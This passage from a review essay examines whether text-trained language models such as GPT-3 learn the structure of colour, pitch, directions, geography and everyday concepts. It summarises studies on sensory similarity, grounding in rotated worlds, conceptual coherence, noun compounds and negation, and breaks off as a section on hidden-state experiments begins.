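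Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extended the question to sounds and tastes in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, which tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt described the items and the rating scale, gave three example pairs with human ratings, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate. They used the same three examples for every pair in a domain, so the prompt gave a model very little information about the human ratings. They averaged ten model ratings for each pair.

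The table gives the highest reported correlation with people's judgments for each domain. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Domain | Items | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
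| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

GPT-3 didn't have the highest score in any domain, but it did well in some. GPT-4 beat the average of the other two models by 0.16 on pitch, 0.15 on colour and 0.14 on consonants, so GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.76, 0.69 and 0.43. GPT-4 also beat their average by 0.16 on taste, but scored no higher than GPT-3.5's 0.54, so GPT-3 scored about 0.2 at most. The article calls its oldest model only "GPT-3", so these scores may not belong to the 2020 base model.

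The human data for colour, loudness, taste and timbre came from earlier publications, which the models could have encountered in training. Marjieh and colleagues collected new data online for pitch (55 people) and consonants (64 people), so the models can't have memorised those ratings. The ratings from one half of the participants correlated with those from the other half at 0.95 for pitch but only 0.63 for consonants. GPT-4's modest 0.57 on consonants is therefore close to the best that any model could do. Without a similar measure of how much people agree about timbre, we can't tell whether the low score there is also close to the limit.

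New ratings don't rule out the possibility that a model is applying theory it has read. Web pages and textbooks explain at length that notes an octave apart sound alike, and that "b" and "p" both use the lips. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings of consonants, 78% of its explanations contained the word "articulation". It also mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 cases where one note had twice the frequency of the other. A model that applies a theory it has read is still learning from text, and applying it correctly to 300 pairs of tones is more than recitation. But this differs from inferring that notes an octave apart sound alike from scattered remarks about music.

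### What the question gives away

The models received colours as hex codes, which web designers use to specify how much red, green and blue a colour contains. The code #FF0000 stands for (255, 0, 0), a pure red, and #A020F0 stands for (160, 32, 240), a purple. A program that knew nothing about colour could work out the distance between them:

√(95² + 32² + 240²) ≈ 260

GPT-4 could have calculated the distance between two colour codes and rated distant colours as less similar. To test for this, Marjieh and colleagues gave it colour names such as "azure" and "amber" instead of codes. The correlation between its ratings and people's fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, so it evidently didn't depend on that calculation. When they replaced each colour with a list of words that people associated with it, the correlation was still 0.53. This is good evidence that text carries information about colour similarity,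 but it comes from GPT-4, which was also trained on images.

The images may not have mattered much. GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch, where pictures wouldn't help. When it received pictures of the colours, its correlation was 0.77, slightly lower than with names or codes. The picture version was at a slight disadvantage, because GPT-4 had no example ratings and rated each pair only once.

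The loudness result is the easiest to explain away. The eight tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and a program that subtracted one number from the other would probably score well. Subtraction can't explain the results for pitch, because people's ratings don't simply fall as the gap between two notes grows. The number of semitones between frequencies f₁ and f₂ is

12 log₂(f₂ / f₁)

so doubling the frequency raises a note by 12 semitones, or one octave. Similarity falls with distance but jumps at exactly 12 semitones, both in people's ratings and in the models'.

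Marjieh and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to GPT-3's ratings of pitch and obtained the spiral that psychologists draw, with one turn per octave. They had first averaged the ratings over all pairs the same number of semitones apart. Averaging guarantees some of the regularity, much as the months formed a neat circle because their co-occurrence depended mostly on the gap between them. The spiral's smoothness is therefore poor evidence about GPT-3, and the jump at 12 semitones is much better evidence because averaging couldn't have produced it.

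To check whether GPT-3 was looking up frequencies in a memorised table of musical notes, the researchers shifted each tone randomly by a tenth of a semitone, so that it no longer matched any standard note. GPT-3's correlation with people on these shifted tones was 0.86, so it didn't depend on an exact match. This is the strongest result for GPT-3 in the study.

The published colour map, based on GPT-4's ratings, shows the familiar colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings had also produced a colour wheel in the group's earlier work.

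### Where one colour ends and another begins

Knowing that two shades are similar is different from knowing what people call them. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to name 330 standard colour samples, choosing each name from a list of 15. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two sets of names group the samples identically and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

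GPT-3's colour names agreed with people's at 0.39 in English and 0.35 in Russian. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 in both languages, and GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian. English speakers in an earlier laboratory study agreed with the new English data at 0.73 to 0.75, so even GPT-4 fell well short of human agreement. For example, GPT-4 called 46 samples turquoise, but that was people's most common name for only 15.

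Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*sínij*) and light blue (*golubój*). GPT-4 divided the blues in the same way when the prompt was in Russian, although the colour codes were the same as in the English version. GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction. A formula that converts codes into similarities would give the same answer in both languages, so the models must have learned the distinction from the way Russian speakers write about colours.

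However, when the researchers replaced hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, GPT-4's colour naming got worse, though its similarity ratings held up. Hex codes are common on web pages, often next to a colour name, and the researchers think GPT-4 relied heavily on them for naming. Some of its apparent knowledge of the boundaries between colours may therefore be knowledge of how web designers label hex codes.

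Marjieh and colleagues present their scores as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. A high score shows that the information is in the text, but a low score may only mean that a particular model failed to extract it. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, describe a study by Xu et al. that uses language models for a related purpose, to separate the contribution of language to human concepts from that of the senses and movement.

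### Teaching GPT-3 to read a map

A model's similarity map can be correct even if the model can't connect it to anything. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether GPT-3 could connect a whole domain to an outside system after learning where only part of it belonged. Someone lost in the woods does this when they are shown which way is north and work out where south is.

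Since GPT-3 could only read text, Patel and Pavlick represented small worlds as text. For directions, they used 672 grids of zeros with a single 1, each with between one and eight rows and columns. A grid with the 1 in its top right corner was labelled "northeast", for instance. One set of labels was the eight compass directions, and another was six spatial words such as "left" and "top". For colours, they paired 367 names with their red, green and blue values, using data from Abdou and colleagues.

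The researchers compared GPT-3 with four sizes of GPT-2. They describe their GPT-3 as a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on text, which fits davinci, the untuned model. None of the models received further training, so their only labelled examples were in the prompt, which contained about 20 grids or 60 to 70 colours. Adding more examples did not significantly improve the results.

In the easier test, the prompt included every direction and GPT-3 had to label a new grid. Its first answer was right 43% of the time for compass directions, and one of its three answers was right 88% of the time. The GPT-2 models' first answers were right 10% to 13% of the time, about the same as picking one of the eight directions at random.

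In the harder test, the prompt covered only part of the domain. It might show only north, east and northeast, and then ask about a grid where the answer was "southwest". For colours, it contained red, green, blue, the three colours halfway between them, and 57 others near one of those six. GPT-3 then had to name colours from elsewhere in the space, without a list of names to choose from.

### Rotated and scrambled worlds

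GPT-3 might have passed these tests by recalling a web page that lists colour codes next to their names, so Patel and Pavlick repeated the tests with the whole domain rotated. If the right side of the grid is now "north" and the bottom is "east", the left side must be "south" and the top "west". Relying on the usual layout would give the wrong answer, "west", for the left side, but a model can still work out the right answer if it knows how the directions relate to one another.

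Colours can be rotated too, because each one is a point in a three-dimensional space. One rotation changes (r, g, b) into (r, 255 − b, g). The name "green" then belongs to (0, 255, 255), which is normally cyan, and "blue" belongs to (0, 0, 0), which is normally black. The rotation preserves the distance between every pair of colours, so green and blue are still 361 units apart.

In another control, the researchers assigned the names to points at random. This destroys the relations between the colours, so knowing those relations no longer helps. The table shows GPT-3's results on the parts of each domain that the prompt left out.

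| | Usual layout | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words, first answer | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Spatial words, any of three answers | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions, first answer | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Compass directions, any of three answers | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours, any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in rotated worlds as in the usual one, which is hard to explain by recall of familiar layouts. When the prompt contained a colour code and no examples, GPT-3 gave the right name only 7.3% of the time, which is further evidence against recall. Its scores fell sharply when the names were random, so it was using the relations between items.

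The 13% for colours is the score with random names, whereas picking one of the 367 names at random would be right about 0.3% of the time. In the paper's text, GPT-3 also scores more than 40% for its first answer on colours, but that figure matches an easier version in which the examples came from all over the colour space (42%). When the examples came mostly from one region, the score was 23%.

The random control is also evidence against the possibility that GPT-3 was only eliminating the three directions in the prompt, which were never the right answer. Guessing among the other five would be right 20% of the time with one guess and 60% with three different guesses, which is exactly GPT-3's score for three answers. But elimination would work just as well with random labels, and GPT-3 scored only 9% on those.

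### Partial credit

Neither control rules out copying. Patel and Pavlick accepted part of a name as correct, so "red" counted as a right answer for "deep tuscan red". A model could therefore repeat the name of the closest code in the prompt, and label many greens "green" and many blues "blue" without having learned anything about colour. Copying would also work in a rotated world, where the distances are the same, and fail with random names. The table shows the same pattern.

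Patel and Pavlick also scored the answers by exact name, and GPT-3 can't copy a full name that isn't in the prompt. Its first answer was right for 19% of colours in the usual layout, 20% in rotated ones and 8% when the names were placed at random. It isn't clear why the last figure is as high as 8%, since nothing in the prompt should help with a randomly placed name. But the gap between 8% and 20% suggests that GPT-3 had already learned something about how named colours are related.

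The evidence on compass directions is weaker when scored this way. GPT-3's first answer was right only 10% of the time, below the 13% expected from a random guess among the eight directions. With three answers it scored 35%, below the 37.5% expected from three different random guesses. That 35% was still higher than the 13% it scored with random labels, so the relations between directions made some difference, but not enough for GPT-3 to name the missing directions reliably.

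GPT-3 did no better than guessing on compound directions when the prompt contained only north, south, east and west. It scored 12% on the corners of the grid, even though the lenient scoring should have accepted "north" for "northeast". It could label new compound directions if the prompt included other compound directions. The word "northeast" surely appeared many thousands of times in GPT-3's training data, so the model may have treated the four labels in the prompt as the only ones allowed. A person might well do the same, but would probably then answer "north" or "east".

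GPT-3's colour answers were on average 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random. One of its mistakes was answering "wine" for "dark red", which is 76.5 units away. The smallest GPT-2 averaged 328 because it often produced words that weren't colours. Copying from the prompt could also lead to near misses, so these distances can support the exact scores but not replace them.

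Patel and Pavlick conclude that the conceptual structure GPT-3 learned from text might be nearly the same as one learned through contact with the world, and that a few examples could connect the two. The colour results give this some support, but "nearly the same" is too strong for a model that gives the exact colour name one time in five. They acknowledge that a text grid and a colour code are very simple stand-ins for the world, and that turning more complex sights into numbers would lose much of their meaning.

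### Using directions under unfamiliar rules

GPT-3 inferred rotated layouts from examples. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead described a new layout to models and asked them to use it. They accepted that studies such as Patel and Pavlick's had shown that text-trained models learn the structure of directions, and wanted to know whether the models could reason with it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, but not GPT-3.

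In the spatial task, the models had to give the coordinates of objects from a description that used compass directions. In the usual system, east is (1, 0) and north is (0, 1), so an object two steps north of the centre is at (0, 2). In a rotated version, north might be (1, 0), which puts the object at (2, 0). Other versions swapped the axes or permuted the directions at random. All versions require the same reasoning and differ only in what the directions mean.

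Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to ten other tasks. They asked for code that would draw an object upside down, guitar chords for an instrument with altered strings, and notes from well-known melodies in a different key. To check that a model had understood the new rule, they also asked it a much simpler question that depended on the rule. In the task about directions, for example, the model only had to state what each direction now meant.

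The models performed above chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill but also depend on procedures that work only under familiar conditions. This seems right, although a drop in performance doesn't mean a model lacks the structure. Most people would also make more mistakes with a map on which north pointed right, even though they know how the four directions are related.

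GPT-3's scores stayed steady on rotated grids, and the contrast is probably due more to differences between the tasks than between the models. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 about 20 examples of the new layout, while Wu and colleagues gave their models only a description. GPT-3 was also wrong most of the time in the usual layout, so its scores had less room to fall. Later, more capable models did clearly better when the layout was familiar.

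### Directions between real places

In both experiments, the prompt contained all the spatial information a model needed. Questions about real towns also test whether it has learned their locations. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point to evidence that word co-occurrence alone is enough to recover some properties of geographical maps.

In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked eight small open models about 506 electoral wards in English cities and the towns around them. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the largest was less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size. The questions covered direction, distance and whether one area borders or lies within another, for example "Is Prescot west of Todmorden?"

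The researchers paired each yes/no question with its opposite and counted how often a model got both right. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. A model that always answers yes would get half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. The table shows results for five of the models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Single questions right | Both right | Both right, with reasoning |
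|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 10.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 20.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 0.3% | 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 51.7% | 18.1% | 22.6% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer to a question and its opposite nearly every time. Ignorance of British geography can't explain this, because someone who has never heard of Prescot can still tell that it isn't both west and east of Todmorden. The low scores for pairs are therefore better evidence of a problem with direction or distance than the low scores for single questions, which may only show that the models didn't know where the wards were.

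With reasoning, all eight models got more pairs right on yes/no questions, and Qwen3-8B almost quadrupled its score. These results don't fit Radouane and colleagues' description of reasoning as largely ineffective. But reasoning hurt some models when they had to choose among three wards. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 71.7% to 50.6% on single questions of this type.

Some of the mistakes about distance are debatable. The researchers counted two wards as close if they were less than about 48 km apart, but didn't tell the models this in the main test. Llama's yes/no answers fit a limit of about 17 km better, which is a reasonable idea of "close" in a city. Even so, adding measurements to the questions didn't improve the models' answers, and neither did stating the limit. The models apparently had trouble connecting a word such as "close" with a number they had been given.

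For every model outside the Mistral family, probes trained on the hidden states could also identify whether a question was about direction, distance, borders or some combination of these at least 99.9% of the time. This is much easier than locating a place, which Gurnee and Tegmark's probes attempted, because the wording of a question usually shows its type. A model's hidden states can clearly encode that a question is about direction even if the model answers it inconsistently.

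## Whether GPT-3's concepts stay consistent across tasks and new combinations

A map made from GPT-3's answers to one kind of question may reflect how it represents a domain, or only how it handles that kind of question. Researchers can test for consistency by using the same concepts in several tasks and comparing the maps. They can test whether the concepts extend to new cases by combining words in ways that probably did not appear in GPT-3's training text. Most of the evidence concerns animals, tools and other everyday objects, not colours or directions.

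### Thirty concepts and three tasks

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) used three tasks from cognitive psychology to compare how people and GPT-3 organise 30 concepts. Fifteen were tools, such as "hammer" and "chisel", and fifteen were reptiles and amphibians, such as "cobra" and "salamander".

1. In the feature task, participants list properties of each concept and then judge whether every concept has every property on the combined list. Concepts that share many properties count as similar.
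2. In the triplet task, participants choose which of two words is closer in meaning to a third.
3. In the rating task, participants rate the similarity of each of the 435 possible pairs from 1 to 7.

A different group of people did each task. Dutch speakers had supplied the features for an earlier study, 18 online workers made 3,600 triplet choices, and ten others rated all the pairs.

GPT-3 listed features five times for each concept, which produced 580 different features. The researchers then asked it about all 17,400 concept-feature pairs, with questions such as "Are alligators ectothermic?" GPT-3 had listed only 786 of these pairs, but it answered yes to 7,845. For the triplet task, it received the same triplets as the people.

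Suresh and colleagues describe the model as the DaVinci variant of GPT-3, but their sample answers come from models labelled davinci-002 and davinci-003. These are most likely text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were both trained further after next-token prediction, so the study probably isn't direct evidence about the 2020 base model.

### Measuring how well two maps agree

Two maps can have the same structure but differ in position, size and orientation. Procrustes analysis removes these differences before comparing them. It moves both maps to a common centre and scales each one so that the squared distances from the centre add up to one. It then rotates, reflects and resizes the second map to fit the first as closely as possible. If concept i is at xᵢ in one map and yᵢ in the other, the squared Procrustes correlation is

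r² = 1 − min Σ |xᵢ − sQyᵢ|²

Here Q is a rotation or reflection, s is a change of size, and "min" is the smallest total any choice of Q and s can give. A perfect fit gives r² = 1, and an r² of 0.8 means one map accounts for 80% of the variation in the other.

A high r² can hide large differences between two maps. Suppose one map puts "snake" at (−3, 1), "lizard" at (−3, −1), "hammer" at (3, 1) and "saw" at (3, −1). A second map is the same except that "hammer" and "saw" have swapped places. The maps differ in which tool is closer to the snake, and no rotation or reflection can make them match. But r² is still 0.81, because the gap between animals and tools accounts for most of the spread in both maps.

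### How consistent people and GPT-3 were

The table shows how well the maps from different tasks agreed with one another.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and pair ratings | 0.84 | Below 0.5 |
| Triplets and pair ratings | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |

The next table compares each of GPT-3's maps with each of the human ones.

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
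|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Pair ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may have no stable "core" of concepts behind its answers. They argue that people use the same core for many different tasks. A model like GPT-3 computes the vector for each word from the surrounding text, so changing the task could change how its concepts are organised.

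Most of GPT-3's inconsistency comes from the pair ratings. Without them, the only comparison left is between features and triplets, where GPT-3 scored 0.72, equal to the lowest human score on any comparison. But people scored 0.96 on this one, so GPT-3 was still less consistent than people on the two tasks it did well.

The pair ratings could be poor for reasons that have little to do with GPT-3's concepts. The prompt defined all seven points of the scale in one sentence, asked for a single number and gave no examples. GPT-3 rated pitch well in a study by Marjieh and colleagues, who included example ratings and averaged several answers per pair. This suggests that GPT-3 can handle the rating format, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

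Noise alone can also make two tasks disagree. If two measurements of the same structure have independent errors, the squared correlation between them is roughly the product of their squared correlations with the true structure. So if one task captures 90% of the variation in GPT-3's concepts and another captures only 40%, the squared correlation between them would be about 0.36. Repeating the ratings with different wordings would help to show whether noise is the cause. Answers that varied at random would point to noise, while a stable but unusual pattern would suggest that GPT-3 organises the concepts differently when it rates them.

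The researchers tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This brought the models' maps closer to people's, but it made only some of the models more consistent across tasks, and none came near human consistency. This is some evidence against the idea that the models already had a core and only needed more time to use it.

The choice of concepts is a bigger limitation. In 52% of possible triplets, exactly one of the two options is in the same category as the target, as when the choice for "paint brush" is between "chisel" and "toad". In the rest, the category doesn't help, and some have no obvious answer, such as whether an anvil is more like a caiman or a tortoise. If people always chose the option from the same category when they could and otherwise chose at random, a map that only separated tools from reptiles would predict 76% of their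 choices. The human map predicted 75% of the human choices that the researchers had set aside for testing, and GPT-3's map predicted 78% of GPT-3's test choices.

The triplets may therefore have measured little beyond the difference between tools and reptiles. The LessWrong post *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* also points out that all the concepts were concrete objects. The study is good evidence that GPT-3's similarity judgments depended heavily on the question, but it can't show how well GPT-3 understood relations within a domain.

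The explanation based on context is also incomplete, because GPT-3's token embeddings are fixed and its hidden states could change with the context while preserving the relations between concepts. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a "conceptual subspace" emerges in Llama-3.1 70B, a much newer base model, when it has to name a concept from its description. This makes it plausible that next-token prediction can produce some shared organisation of concepts, though it doesn't show that GPT-3 had one.

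### Vectors taken from "GPT-3"

Suresh and colleagues also tested vectors that they describe as coming from GPT-3's hidden units. The map based on these vectors had an r² of 0.66 with the map based on GPT-3's features. The feature map matched the human maps better than the hidden-unit map did, and better than maps from word2vec and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

The vectors were almost certainly text embeddings, because OpenAI didn't let outsiders read GPT-3's hidden states. The company offered two likely sources. One is a family of embedding models, including text-similarity-davinci-001, that OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* describes as "descendants of GPT-3". The other is the replacement introduced in *New and improved embedding model*. Its vectors have 1,536 numbers, one-eighth as many as the davinci-001 vectors.

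The davinci-001 embeddings also reflect the contrastive training that Neelakantan and colleagues describe, so the 0.66 figure compares two related models as well as two methods. That makes it weak evidence that GPT-3's answers conflict with its own internal vectors.

### Feature lists for 1,854 objects

GPT-3's feature lists had already done well in a much larger study. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) asked the DaVinci version of the model about 1,854 objects, with questions such as "What are the properties of a chair?" Each prompt began with three example objects and features that people had listed for them. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times with different examples.

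After the researchers cleaned the lists and removed rare features, GPT-3 had an average of 67 features per object, compared with 13 in the McRae norms and 36 in the CSLB norms, two human collections. The researchers represented each object as a vector that recorded how often each feature came up, and measured similarity as the cosine between two vectors. The table shows how well these similarities correlated with people's judgments.

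| Human judgments | McRae features | CSLB features | GPT-3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness, 55 word pairs | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Similarity, 26 word pairs | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Similarity, 317 objects | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The comparison of 317 objects covers about 50,000 pairs and is much more informative than the other two. GPT-3's features predicted people's similarity judgments about as well as the better human list did, and the two explained mostly the same variation. GPT-3's features also separated categories such as birds, fruits and vehicles at least as clearly as the human features did, except for clothing.

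GPT-3 was close to people on the broad categories but didn't reproduce their finer organisation exactly. Among 45 land animals, GPT-3's features put farm animals close together, while the human CSLB features grouped dangerous animals more closely.

Hansen and Hebart point out that GPT-3 may have imitated the way people produced features in the three examples instead of giving all the information it had learned. But the examples can't have supplied the facts about most of the other objects, so GPT-3 must have learned many of those facts from text.

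The researchers, not GPT-3, calculated the similarities, so the study shows that GPT-3's answers contain enough information to reconstruct much of how people organise objects. It doesn't test whether GPT-3 could combine that information when asked for a rating. The poor pair ratings in the study by Suresh and colleagues suggest that it sometimes couldn't.

*AI-Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* combines features listed by people with features generated by language models, and checks the quality of the combined collection against human judgments. The collection predicts people's similarity judgments better than a comparable one made by people alone.

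### Object concepts in later models

Members of the group behind the three-task study later tested 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). Each model made 35,000 triplet choices about 128 concrete objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". The researchers turned each model's choices into a 30-dimensional map and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, again using Procrustes analysis.

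Models tuned to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without such tuning. Tuning appeared to pull items in the same category closer together and push different categories apart. The number of parameters and training on images had limited influence. The limited effect of image training is relevant to passive learning from text, because it suggests that images aren't essential for much of the structure that these triplet choices measure. The researchers also repeated their analyses with 213 emotion words, extending the work beyond concrete objects.

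Tuned models may have done better partly because they are better at answering questions. The prompt told the model to reply only with the name of an item. For base models, the researchers added the word "Answer:" but gave no examples of correct replies. So a base model could have learned which two items are similar and still write something unhelpful.

Studdiford and colleagues argue that giving people and models similar tests makes it more likely that any differences between them reflect their concepts and not the method. That is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier finding that GPT-3 produced very different maps in different tasks. Their new study used only triplets, so it can't show whether later models are more consistent across tasks than GPT-3 was.

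### What a stew skillet is

A noun compound combines two nouns into one name, such as "soup spoon". The second noun, the head, normally names the kind of thing (a soup spoon is a spoon), and the first, the modifier, describes it.

People interpret even new noun compounds in fairly predictable ways. In 2019, Beth Levin, Lelia Glass and Dan Jurafsky proposed that the interpretation depends on whether the compound names an artifact or a natural kind. For an artifact, the modifier usually describes how people make or use it, so a "stew skillet" is a skillet for making stew. For a natural kind, the modifier is more likely to describe an essential property, so "swamp squash" suggests a squash that grows in swamps.

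*Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (Li, Carlson and Potts, 2022) tested whether GPT-3 follows the same principles. Its three experiments used the Instruct-GPT Davinci model, a tuned version of GPT-3.

The first experiment used 38 compounds from Levin's study. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: the question that people had answered, a bare template, and the template with three human examples added. They ran each at four temperatures (a higher temperature makes the output more random). They classified the 456 answers by the relation between the two nouns, without knowing which prompt or temperature had produced them.

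The distribution of relations in GPT-3's answers correlated with that in people's answers at up to 0.93. This is an average of four correlations, one for each combination of artifact and natural kind. Even a very crude strategy, always describing how people make or use the thing, would have scored about 0.49. But an average of 0.93 requires each of the four correlations to be at least 0.72, so GPT-3 must have given different kinds of answers for compounds such as "stream vegetable", where people mostly mention the plant's environment or its perceptible properties.

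The researchers excluded answers that didn't define the compound properly, such as GPT-3's definition of "stew chickpea" as a stew made with chickpeas. They excluded 18% of the human answers and at most 5% of GPT-3's when its prompt included examples, so they suggest that GPT-3 may in some sense be more systematic than people. But this advantage came mainly from the examples. The researchers excluded 11% to 29% of GPT-3's answers when it was given the question that people had answered, and 29% to 37% when it was given the bare template.

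In the second experiment, the researchers made up new compounds, such as "leaf necklace" and "Biden burrito", in case GPT-3 had encountered Levin's data in training. GPT-3's suggestions for "Biden burrito" included a burrito eaten by Biden and a burrito named after him. When the prompt included examples, the researchers excluded 6% to 11% of the answers. They had no large set of human answers for these compounds, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 usually gave usable definitions, but not that they resembled people's.

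### Compounds made of nonsense words

GPT-3 could have done well in both experiments by relying on the particular words. "Skillet" often occurs in sentences about cooking, and "squash" in sentences about growing things. A model could learn these patterns without general categories of artifacts or natural kinds.

The third experiment replaced the nouns with two nonsense strings, "gmtomflxri" and "putrlv". Each prompt gave an example definition of an ordinary compound, such as "strawberry cookie", then defined the two strings and asked what their combination meant. If "gmtomflxri" was a tropical yellow fruit and "putrlv" a piece of furniture, a "gmtomflxri putrlv" should be a kind of furniture. GPT-3 had to work out from the definitions that one string named a natural kind and the other an artifact.

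The correlation with people's answers fell to 0.105. The researchers excluded about a third of GPT-3's answers even at the temperature with the fewest exclusions. About 30% of the excluded answers reversed the two nouns, for instance by describing the equivalent of a "banana table" as a banana. Li and colleagues found no convincing evidence that GPT-3 reasoned about categories, and they conclude that it may instead have relied on patterns associated with particular words.

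The clearest failures are the reversals, which break the rule that an "X Y" is a kind of Y. This rule applies to any pair of nouns, familiar or not, so it is the sort of rule with variables that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked. Only about one answer in ten was a reversal, so GPT-3 seems to have had some grasp of the rule without applying it reliably.

The low correlation is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers about nonsense words, such as "gmtomflxri putrlv", with people's answers about the original compounds, such as "stew skillet". People might also answer differently if given the nonsense words. For compounds of two artifacts, 57% of GPT-3's answers described a location, whereas none of the human answers about the original compounds did. The definitions may well have encouraged this. For example, the first word could be defined as "a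 room with furniture" and the second as "a tool with blades", and it would be reasonable to interpret the compound as a tool kept in a room.

The third experiment also used fewer examples, with one example compound compared with three in the most successful prompts for real words. Its exclusion rate of about a third is close to the rate for real words in the template without examples, so the nonsense words may not be the only reason for the failure. Giving people the same prompts, and giving GPT-3 three examples, would have made the result much easier to interpret.

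*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar tests of newer models, including tests with made-up nouns that the context identified as either a container or its contents. In one comparison involving containers and contents, people preferred one interpretation 94% of the time. Both models favored the same interpretation, but less consistently: Qwen3-32B did so 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 75%. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured Qwen's preference from its probabilities but asked GPT-5.4 to choose.

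### The dog that John doesn't own

The continuation "It has a red collar" makes sense after "John owns a dog" but not after "John doesn't own a dog". To handle this correctly, a model has to combine "doesn't" with the rest of the sentence, whatever the noun is.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and the base model davinci on such sentences. Their first experiment compared the probability of a continuation R that refers to the dog with that of a neutral continuation N, such as "It is not a big deal". For each opening sentence C, they calculated

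P(R | C) / [P(R | C) + P(N | C)]

This should be higher after "John owns a dog". The test covered four contrasts, with 16 sentence pairs each. The models got almost all pairs right for three of them: a plain statement against a negated one, having something against wanting it, and managing to do something against failing to do it. They did no better than chance on pairs like "I know that Michael baked a cake" and "I doubt that Michael baked a cake". People's choices were also less clear on this contrast.

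These results are more favourable to GPT-3 than Lenci's brief account of the study suggests, but they could have a shallow explanation. A model might have learned that sentences with "not" often come before phrases like "it's not a big deal", without keeping track of whether there is a dog.

The second experiment put two nouns in each sentence, so that the model couldn't find the answer from a general association with negation. After "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat", the model should prefer "The shirt is blue" to "The hat is blue". The researchers swapped the nouns and the order of the two clauses to make four versions of each sentence. They also tested continuations such as "The hat that she tried on didn't fit", which refers to a new hat and so makes more sense for the item Mary didn't find.

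People chose the expected continuation almost every time. GPT-3 consistently did better than the GPT-2 models but worse than people. It scored much lower when the researchers counted an item as correct only if the model got all four versions right. Some drop is inevitable under the stricter rule. A model that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 52% of the time. But someone who understands the sentences has no reason to choose differently when the nouns swap places.

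GPT-3 preferred the same noun in all four versions for only 7% of the items, compared with 52.3% for the smallest GPT-2, so its preference evidently depended on which thing Mary had found. Schuster and Linzen conclude that its behaviour was still not systematic, because its answers varied with the exact order and combination of words. That seems right for this version of GPT-3, though a model that isn't fully systematic can still use a partly general rule.

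The researchers also had GPT-3 write its own continuations, in case it would never produce the prepared ones. An annotator found that 52.3% of the references in its text were to the thing that existed and 21.1% were to the thing that didn't. In one such mistake, GPT-3 followed "Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag" with "The bag is not stuffed." For the largest GPT-2, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, the figures were 43.8% and 22.3%. GPT-3's extra size and data made it refer more often to things that existed, but hardly reduced its references to things that didn't.

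Lack of contact with the world doesn't easily explain these errors. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but "not" doesn't name an object that a model could learn to recognise by seeing. It mostly changes the meaning of other words, and text contains an enormous number of examples of this. Schuster and Linzen thought more data alone was unlikely to solve the problem. They suggested giving models an explicit memory for the things a text mentions, training them on annotated meanings, or letting them learn in situations where it matters whether the dog exists.

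## How domain structure is looked for inside a model

GPT-3's inconsistent answers could mean that it never learned a domain's structure, or that it learned the structure but used it unreliably. Researchers can sometimes tell which in experiments on a model's hidden states. None of these experiments used GPT-3's weights. They used open language models, or small models that the researchers trained on one game or one city's streets.

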